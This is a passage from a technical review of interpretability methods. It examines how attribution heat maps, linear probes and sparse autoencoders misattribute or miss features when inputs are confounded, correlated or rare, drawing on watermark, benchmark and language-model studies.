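The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. They did better when no picture had one, presumably because its absence shifted all the scores by a similar amount and left their order mostly intact. The networks trained on balanced data scored about the same in every test condition.

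Clark and colleagues then explained every test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. They used five methods with default settings: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Deconvolution and LRP both pass a signal backwards through the network, using different rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used LRP to find the source tags on horse pictures. For comparison, Clark and colleagues used the picture's pixel values and the output of an edge-detection filter as explanations. Neither involves a trained network.

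They took the absolute value of each pixel's score, averaged it over the three colour channels, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i\in W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the importance of pixel *i*, *W* is the set of $D_w$ = 1,983 watermark pixels, and *D* = 16,384 is the total number of pixels. An RIW of 2 means that the watermark pixels got twice the average importance. The table gives the mean RIW for cat pictures, first with the watermark and then without it.

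| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | No-watermark networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38, 1.06 | 1.36, 1.08 | 1.82, 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89, 1.11 | 1.72, 1.03 | 2.44, 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87, 1.10 | 1.70, 1.03 | 2.38, 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97, 1.17 | 1.76, 1.08 | 2.32, 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11, 1.01 | 1.77, 0.99 | 3.18, 1.13 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 | 1.79, 1.07 |
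| Pixel values (no network) | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 | 1.40, 0.97 |

The presence of a watermark in the picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method, while the watermark's role in training, as a useful clue or a balanced distraction, explained at most 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly highlight whatever stands out in a picture, largely regardless of what the network has learned.

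The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. The accuracy table suggests that they did respond to it. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. On average, the unfamiliar patch seems to have shifted their predictions towards "cat". The watermark therefore deserved some credit under the definition based on use, although the result seems absurd under the information definition.

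The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is much stronger evidence. The watermark greatly affected one group's accuracy and barely affected the other's, yet a single heat map from either group would have shown a bright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on edited pictures, so the finding about horses does not depend on heat maps alone.

### What absolute values and ratios hide

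Taking absolute values can hide the difference between a network that relies on the watermark and one that has learned to cancel it. Suppose two watermark pixels each score +5 in a confounded network, so together they push the output towards "dog" by 10. In a balanced network that has learned to cancel the watermark, they might score +5 and −5, which leaves the output unchanged. The absolute values total 10 in both networks. Adding the signed scores over the watermark would separate these cases for methods whose scores add up to the change in output, such as integrated gradients.

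Dividing by the picture's mean importance hides differences in scale. If one network gives watermark pixels an average score of 4 and other pixels 2, and a second network gives them 2 and 1 respectively, the RIW is about 1.8 for both, although the watermark contributes twice as much in the first. Some normalisation is necessary because different methods and networks produce scores on different scales. But RIW can also rise because the animal became less important, even if the watermark's score did not change.

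Clark and colleagues calculated the 3% figure over pictures with and without watermarks together, so the large effect of adding a watermark makes every other effect look small. Using the means and standard errors they report, we estimate that among watermarked pictures alone, the watermark's role in training explains roughly 11% of the variance for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. These shares are still modest, but they suggest that the attributions contain more information about training than the 3% figure implies.

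None of this justifies the usual practice of showing an absolute heat map for one network, but it does make the study better evidence against that practice than against the underlying scores. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of convolutional network and did not control how informative the animals themselves were.

### Bright pixels and black baselines

In the most telling part of the study, the researchers repeated the experiment and changed only how the computer stores colours, using 0 for white and 1 for black. The new networks relied on the watermark just as much, with an AUROC of 92.2 on confounded pictures and 78.2 on balanced ones. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave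 the area more importance when the watermark was present.

The baseline explains much of this reversal. With a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score for a pixel is its value times the average gradient along the path. A watermark brightens pixels, which raises their values under the usual encoding and lowers them under the inverted one. If the gradients stay about the same, the scores rise or fall with the pixel values. Integrated gradients misses dark objects against a black baseline for the same reason. The edge filter gives the same absolute values under both encodings, so these methods were not simply finding edges.

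In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and stored each one as hue, lightness and saturation. They then adjusted the lightness values to follow one of three distributions, with means of one third (dark), one half (normal) and two thirds (bright).

| Dataset | Animals: dark, normal, bright | Vehicles: dark, normal, bright |
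|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 7,500, 7,500, 0 | 0, 7,500, 7,500 |
| Balanced | 3,750, 7,500, 3,750 | 3,750, 7,500, 3,750 |
| Baseline | 0, 15,000, 0 | 0, 15,000, 0 |

In the confounded dataset, all dark pictures show animals and all bright pictures show vehicles. Networks trained on it scored 96.8 on similar pictures, 64.3 on balanced ones and 87.0 on the baseline test set. The other networks scored between 87.5 and 89.8 on all three test sets.

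Darkness and brightness were equally informative to the confounded networks, so an attribution method that tracked information should give the lightness channel extra credit in both dark and bright pictures. Only deconvolution did this, and only slightly. It also showed no difference between dark, normal and bright pictures for the other networks, as it should. The remaining four methods gave lightness more credit in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. Multiplying by the pixel value would produce this pattern, because a typical lightness value in a dark picture is half that in a bright one.

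The scores for dark and bright pictures differed more when the networks had learned to rely on lightness, especially with LRP-αβ. The training data therefore had some effect, but a user with only one network could not tell how much of the score came from it. Deconvolution did best here, but it did no better than the other methods with watermarks.

### Four benchmarks and their answers

Earlier benchmarks control different parts of the problem so that the correct answer is known. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, which controls the distribution of the features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) changes the labels of real photographs so that only an added artefact can predict them. *XAI-TRIS* hides simple shapes in noisy pictures.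 *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of most of its models by hand, as AttributionLab does.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it varies | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Joint distribution of the features | Correlation, target function, type of model | Several metrics, including exact Shapley values |
| Zhou and colleagues | The only predictor of the label | Artefact, its visibility, link between old and new labels | The area the artefact can change |
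| *XAI-TRIS* | Shapes that determine the class | Background, classification rule, network | The pixels of the shapes |
| Lee and colleagues | The model's computation | Behaviour, such as interaction or cancellation | Effect on the output relative to a baseline |

XAI-Bench uses distributions such as the multivariate normal, for which a formula gives the exact distribution of the missing features given the others. On real data, that distribution has to be estimated, which makes conditional Shapley values hard to check. In one test, a neural network learned a nonlinear target from features with a correlation of 0.5. The conditional method of Aas and colleagues had a correlation of 0.93 with the true Shapley values, compared with 0.81 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. The test favours the conditional method because the true values were also conditional, as they were in that method's original tests.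 XAI-Bench also includes marginal versions of its metrics, which Liu and colleagues recommend for questions such as why a model refused a loan.

They also found that explanations generally became less faithful as the correlation rose. Their faithfulness score compares each feature's attribution with the change in the model's output when that feature is replaced by the value predicted from the other features. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value depends on its distance from its mean, whereas this test uses its distance from the predicted value. The two distances are the same for independent features but almost unrelated at a correlation of 0.99. Even exact marginal Shapley values would therefore score lower as the correlation rose, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the methods failed.

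Zhou and colleagues come closest to a test on which both definitions agree. They kept each picture's label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, so at *r* = 0.5 the labels are random. The researchers then added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness, to every picture with a positive label. A network that classifies new pictures well must be using the artefact, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label.

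In one test, 100 networks were trained on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 of them reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the area where the artefact could appear. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but a random map would score 40% because the area covered 40% of the picture on average. No method came consistently close to 100%. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, although either one reveals the label.

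Some of the missing 31% may be correct if we count suppressors, which are inputs the network uses even though they don't predict the label by themselves. For example, to tell whether somebody has brightened a patch, a network may have to compare the patch with its surroundings. This explanation is less convincing for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

When *r* is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the artefact, and the right division of credit is less clear. Zhou and colleagues derived a lower limit from Shapley values of accuracy. A nearly perfect network gets about 100% with the artefact, at most *r* with the bird alone, and 50% with neither. The artefact's share of the credit must then be at least

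$$\frac{\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\bigr]}{1-0.5}=1.5-r$$

With *r* = 0.8, it should get at least 70%. SHAP's score for watermarks fell as *r* rose, as expected, but its scores for other artefacts did not.

*XAI-TRIS* deliberately creates suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a network must distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks. The background is a photograph, independent noise, or smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are similar. With smoothed noise, a network can estimate the noise underneath a shape from the pixels around it and subtract it, as the car model did with its engine microphone. The accuracy of a linear model suggests that this happened, since it was 89.7% with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter in the smoothed noise.

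*XAI-TRIS* compared 16 attribution methods on a linear model and two neural networks. Smooth background noise usually lowered their scores. When the shapes could move and rotate, an edge filter that didn't use the network did better than nearly all of the methods on smooth backgrounds. The benchmark counts credit outside the shapes as an error, so a method scores worse if it correctly shows that a network uses the surrounding noise. The comparison with the edge filter is fair only if the user wants to find the shape, because the filter gives no information about how the network finds it.

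Lee and colleagues judge attributions by how the model uses its inputs in all their numerical tables. One of their hand-built models has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class. These inputs cannot change the predicted probabilities, so a correct method gives them zero attribution. DeepLIFT, an older method related to SHAP, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. The researchers found that Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalising step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to 0. The source of the error would probably have remained unclear in a test on a trained network.

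The benchmark also includes conflicts, where one input cancels the effect of another. On these cases, gradient methods had an average squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for sampled Shapley values, because the cancellation switched off the neurons that the gradient flows through. The correct answers are calculated by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually 0, so they depend on the choice of baseline even when the model is fully known.

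One result from Lee and colleagues seems to contradict the watermark study. They trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. The training images either included every combination of shape and background equally often or tended to pair shapes with particular backgrounds. In convolutional networks, about 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape after balanced training, but only about half after unbalanced training. Training coverage therefore seems to have had a large effect on the scores.

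Clark and colleagues explained the same pictures with every network, while Lee and colleagues used a separate set of test pictures for each kind of training. Some of the gap could come from the pictures, but it is so large that the networks probably contribute too. The unbalanced networks may also have relied on the background more heavily than the confounded networks relied on the watermark, which identified the class correctly only 80% of the time. Running both groups of networks on one set of pictures would show how much of the gap comes from training.

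### Untrained networks as a control

A researcher who doesn't know the right answer can at least check what a method reports when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

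In a similar demonstration with a neural network, Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words in each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated statistically significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

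The probe may succeed for reasons other than chance. A random network still maps different words to different activations, so information in the words can survive. The activations may therefore carry information about sentiment even though the network hasn't been trained to use it. That information is like the ignored feature in the running example, except that it is inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues recommend applying the same method to networks with the same architecture and random weights, and counting a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would score higher than all of 99 random networks only 1% of the time. When the researchers used a test of this type on probes, it removed some false findings and made the apparent effects much smaller, though they describe passing it as a very low bar.

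An untrained network is a weak baseline because it controls only for what the architecture and the data produce without learning. It would help to show whether a watermark stands out merely because it is bright, but a trained network could score higher for many reasons unrelated to a shortcut. In the watermark study, integrated gradients gave the watermark an average RIW of 1.89 on cat pictures in the confounded networks. The watermark would seem unimportant if those networks were compared only with the ones that had never seen a watermark, which scored 2.44. Only the balanced networks, which scored 1.72, isolate the effect of the correlation. To train them, a researcher must already suspect the watermark and have enough pictures in which it does not follow the class.

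## Whether the same errors affect features inside language models

Inside a language model, researchers usually have to find a feature before they can score it. A watermark is a known set of pixels, but nobody labels the neurons or directions that a model uses to represent politics or a person's gender. Researchers look for them by fitting statistical tools to the model's activations on some collection of text. Uneven coverage in that text can therefore affect both which features they find and how those features score.

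The most common tools for finding features inside language models are probes, which researchers train on labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat those directions as candidate features.

### Probe directions when variables are correlated

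A linear probe gives a direction in the space of activations. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations in each class and subtract:

$$d=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

Another way is to divide this difference by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Suppose a model stores the first feature of the running example along one axis and the second along another, with noise of variance 0.04 on each. To find a direction for the first feature, we subtract the average activation when that feature is 0, which is (0, 0.2), from the average when it is 1, which is (1, 0.8). This gives *d* = (1, 0.6). The 0.6 is again the gap between 0.2 and 0.8, and it makes a probe along *d* respond to the second feature as well.

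Dividing by the covariance removes most of this. Each axis has a variance of 0.29, and their covariance is 0.15, so *w* is proportional to

$$(0.29\cdot1-0.15\cdot0.6,\;\;0.29\cdot0.6-0.15\cdot1)=(0.2,\;0.024)$$

or (1, 0.12) after rescaling. Without noise, the second number would be exactly 0. With noise, the probe keeps a little of the second feature because it helps to guess the first one when the reading on the first axis is unclear.

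The next table repeats the calculation with other numbers of inputs.

| Inputs in each matching cell, each mixed cell | Difference of means | Divided by covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 250, 250 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 400, 100 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.12) |
| 490, 10 | (1, 0.96) | (1, 0.64) |
| 500, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

As with inverse-probability weights, the correction depends on the mixed inputs. It works well when each mixed cell has 100 inputs, poorly when each has 10, and not at all when the mixed cells are empty.

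Dividing by the covariance also amplifies errors. With 490 and 10 inputs, the activations have a variance of 0.53 along (1, 1), where both features rise together, but only 0.05 along (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls. The division therefore magnifies the second direction about ten times as much as the first, including any sampling error in the class means. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their activations may barely vary along some of them. Adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ reduces the amplification, but the larger the constant, the closer *w* gets to *d*.

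The two directions can differ even when the features are independent. Suppose the model stores the first feature along (1, 0) and the second along (0.6, 0.8), with no noise. The difference of means, *d*, is then (1, 0), the same direction as the first feature. Dividing by the covariance gives *w* = (1, −0.75). The second axis carries no information about the first feature by itself, but the probe uses it to cancel what the second feature adds to the first axis, as the car model used its engine microphone. In this case *w* is better for reading the feature, while adding *d* to the activations is the better way to change it.

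### Gender and profession in biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell nurses from professors in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the probe's training data, so some combinations of the two never appeared. The probe was right only 63% of the time on test data without that correlation. An "oracle" probe trained on data without the correlation reached 93%.

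Reweighting cannot correct for empty cells, so Marks and co-authors used knowledge that the training data did not contain. They found the sparse autoencoder features with the largest effects on the probe, inspected them by hand, and switched off 55 related to gender. After further training on the same biased data, the probe matched the oracle's 93%.

Critics later showed that much of this repair came from individual words. Ten of the 55 features belong to the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but has not yet combined it with its context. The table gives accuracy without the further training, measured on test data that lacks the correlation, both overall and for whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

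| Repair | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off all 55 features | 88.5% | 76% |
| Switch off only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and titles from the biographies | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The last row uses a probe on an earlier layer than the original probe. Deleting the words gave an overall accuracy of 86.5% on the original layer.

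The test shows that a person can repair a probe despite empty cells if they know which variable to remove and can recognise its features. A sparse autoencoder may not be needed for this, because the person could have deleted "she" and "Mrs" from the text instead. A harder test would use variables that no list of words can separate, such as whether an answer is what the user wants or only looks good to them.

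### Toxic text and the topic of conversation

When the data do contain mixed examples, researchers can try to weight them. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* while looking for the parts of a language model responsible for toxic text. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a neuron that responds to politics may be active during many toxic answers even if it doesn't make them toxic.

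The researchers wanted to estimate the indirect effect of a prompt through each part of the model, which is the change in toxicity if that part behaved as it would for a different prompt while everything else still received the original. To remove the influence of topic, they needed the probability of each prompt given its topic, and given both its topic and the activations. These probabilities, called propensity scores, are hard to estimate when each prompt is represented by 768 numbers. Simple estimates produced extreme weights, which made the estimated effects unstable.

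Coverage was also a problem, because a prompt determines the model's activations and hardly any other prompt would produce the same ones. Almost every combination of one prompt with another prompt's activations is therefore missing from the data. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed both prompts and activations to 25 dimensions, which makes different prompts more likely to produce similar activations.

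They then used entropy balancing, which chooses the weights π directly instead of estimating probabilities:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i\pi_i\log\pi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i g_i=0,\quad\sum_i\pi_i=1,\quad\pi_i\ge0$$

Here $g_i$ contains the mean-centred variables for input *i* and their products. The first condition makes the variables uncorrelated in the weighted data. Minimising the sum keeps the weights as even as that condition allows.

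In the running example, the product is 0.25 for the 800 matching inputs and −0.25 for the 200 mixed ones. The two groups must therefore have equal total weight, which means weighting each mixed input four times as heavily as a matching one. Inverse-probability weighting gave the same result. If the mixed cells were empty, no weights could meet the condition and the strict method would visibly fail, whereas the inverse-probability weights looked normal. Fotouhi and colleagues used a looser version that accepts approximate balance and keeps the weights closer to equal, which could hide such a failure.

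Fotouhi and colleagues tested Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers measured whole MLP layers, the blocks that contain a language model's neurons, rather than single neurons. After they adjusted for topic, the effects were spread more evenly over the layers, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it seemed.

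Topic probably can't explain much of this change. Fotouhi and colleagues sorted the prompts into only three topic clusters, and Bloomz's rates of toxic answers in those clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%. We estimate from these rates that topic explains less than 0.2% of the variance in the toxicity label. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the weighting method rather than from removing a bias. Switching off the layers that each analysis ranks highest would help to decide between the analyses, but they left that test for future work.

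### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Correlated neurons give another reason to doubt that a behaviour belongs to a few specific units. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) re-examined a 2025 claim that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then fitted a probe to scores for all 348,160 neurons, using an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets most weights to zero. The remaining neurons are the "hallucination neurons".

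The probe kept nine neurons for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions from web searches. Its AUROC on new questions was 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedical questions and 0.628 for web searches, where 0.5 is chance.

Predictions can be accurate even if the choice of neurons is nearly arbitrary. If two neurons carry the same signal, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all have an L1 penalty of 1, so small chance differences in the data determine which neuron is kept. An L2 penalty, which is based on the squared weights, would be lowest for (½, ½). The table shows three checks Cavus and colleagues ran for this problem, using a separate run for the trivia questions.

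| Questions | Chosen neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unchosen one | Overlap between refits on resampled data | Chosen neurons also ranked highest with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons that two fits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten neurons with six in common would score 6/14, or 0.43.

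The probes for biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, yet the web probe scored 0.809 on biomedical questions. The signal must therefore be spread over many more neurons than either probe used.

Cavus and colleagues also report that the chosen neurons have a causal effect, but their evidence is weak. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Their significance test compared the model without the nine neurons to the normal model, not to the random control. Moreover, silencing neurons that promote hallucination should make a model more accurate, not less. The researchers acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain the result.

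### Rare features and the strength of a representation

Researchers often judge an internal feature's importance by how much of the activations it accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this measure reflects what a network computes. They trained small networks to compute several independent features from 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each feature. Every feature therefore had the same role once the network had computed it.

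To study prevalence, the researchers used two easy features, each a copy of one input, and two hard ones, each depending on whether an odd number of four inputs were 1. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. They measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, averaged over 32 networks. The rare features tended to explain less than common ones of the same difficulty.

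Part of that gap would appear even if the network represented the rare features just as strongly. Suppose a feature is present in a share *p* of the inputs and moves the activations by *s* whenever it is present. The variance it adds is

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

which is 0.25*s*² for the common feature and 0.09*s*² for the rare one. With the same *s*, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one. Comparing the values of *s* would show whether the network also learns a weaker response to rare features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a reason why it might, which is that frequent features effectively receive more training updates and so are learned earlier.

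Difficulty also had an effect. In an experiment with one easy and one hard feature of equal prevalence, the networks had to report both and learned to do so perfectly, but the easy one explained far more variance. A plot of one network's two main directions of variation showed only the easy feature. Anyone who ranked features by variance would have missed the hard one.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare features

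A sparse autoencoder learns by reducing the variance it fails to reconstruct, so leaving out a rare feature adds little to its error. To see how many features autoencoders miss, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

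When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered 43%, almost all among the most frequent. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies make rare features harder to recover, because the features were independent in both tests.

Uneven frequencies cannot explain the failures of the other three types, because these types did better with uneven frequencies than with equal ones. They recovered between 7% and 9% of the features when frequencies were uneven, compared with almost none when frequencies were equal. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features with equal frequencies.

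All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the uneven data, which would normally seem reasonable. We calculate from the frequency distribution that the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations. An autoencoder can therefore miss nine features in ten and still reconstruct most of the data.

### Hedging and absorption

Correlation causes a different error when the dictionary has too few directions. The simplest test in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used an autoencoder with one direction for two features. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs. When the second feature was independent of the first, the direction matched the first. When the second was active only on inputs where the first was active, and on 20% of those, the direction also included the second feature, at about a quarter of the strength of the first.

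We can check that figure. Among inputs where the first feature is active, the average products of the two features' values form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The single direction that best reconstructs these inputs is the matrix's main eigenvector, which is proportional to (1, 0.24), so including some of the second feature reduces the error. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature hedging". It resembles confounding, because the first feature's direction includes part of a correlated feature that has no direction of its own.

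When the features had a weaker positive correlation and could also occur separately, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented hedging. When they were negatively correlated, the direction included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty did not prevent this. An autoencoder with two directions learned both features correctly whether their correlation was positive or negative, as long as neither feature occurred only when the other did.

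Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in the language model Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 directions to trained autoencoders and checking whether the existing directions moved along the new ones more than chance would predict. They tried dictionary sizes from 128 to 65,536. Larger dictionaries had much less hedging, but all had some.

Larger dictionaries are more prone to another error, feature absorption, which arises when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose 400 texts mention an American city other than Detroit, and 100 mention Detroit. With one direction for "American city" and one for "Detroit", the autoencoder needs 400 + 2 × 100 = 600 activations. It can avoid 100 of these by building "American city" into the Detroit direction and leaving the general direction inactive for Detroit. The reconstruction is just as good, because no text mentions Detroit without mentioning an American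 city. A researcher would then find an American city feature that is inactive for Detroit, with no apparent reason for the exception. If she divided the feature's effects by the number of times it is active, that number would be too low because it would leave out the Detroit texts.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in features for the first letter of a word and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Absorption doesn't seem to be worse for rare features. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against absorption, compared absorption with frequency for the 26 letters. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.041), so if anything, common letters had more absorption. Q, J and X all had rates below 0.1. These letters are only one small set of features, and the comparison was meant to check that the penalty also worked for rare features.

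### Larger tests with known features

It is unclear whether trained autoencoders generally reach the solutions the absorption argument predicts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying how many features could occur only with a "parent" feature. None recovered the full set of features, and none learned a direction that met a strict definition of merging two features. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave the same result.

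These autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly but were not very sparse. At the strongest penalty, nearly half of their 256 directions were active on an average input, compared with four to eight true features. With so many active directions in only 64 dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct the data without finding the real features. The absorption argument is about solutions with as few active directions as possible, so this experiment doesn't refute it. Recovery also failed when all the features were independent, so dependence cannot have been the main cause.

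The design also couldn't separate the effects of dependence and rarity, because making one feature depend on another reduced the dependent feature's frequency from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024. Plascencia points this out and proposes a control with matched frequencies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested autoencoders on 16,384 known features with correlations, parent-child relations and uneven frequencies. They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 directions because real dictionaries probably also have fewer directions than there are features. The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when a feature was active, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. At least for those features, the activations therefore contained information that the autoencoders did not extract.

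Stronger correlations lowered the autoencoders' F1 scores only slightly. But we estimate from the formula that generates the correlations that a typical pair had a correlation of about 0.05 in the standard setting and less than 0.1 in the strongest. The test therefore provides little evidence about correlations of 0.6 or 0.9, except where the parent-child relations create them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that nobody can compute an autoencoder's true quality on a real model, so all these numbers come from artificial data. The scores usually used for real models may not reveal the errors. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which some weights had to stay at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour,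 while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. An autoencoder could therefore miss most rare features, or mix correlated ones together, and still do well on these tests.
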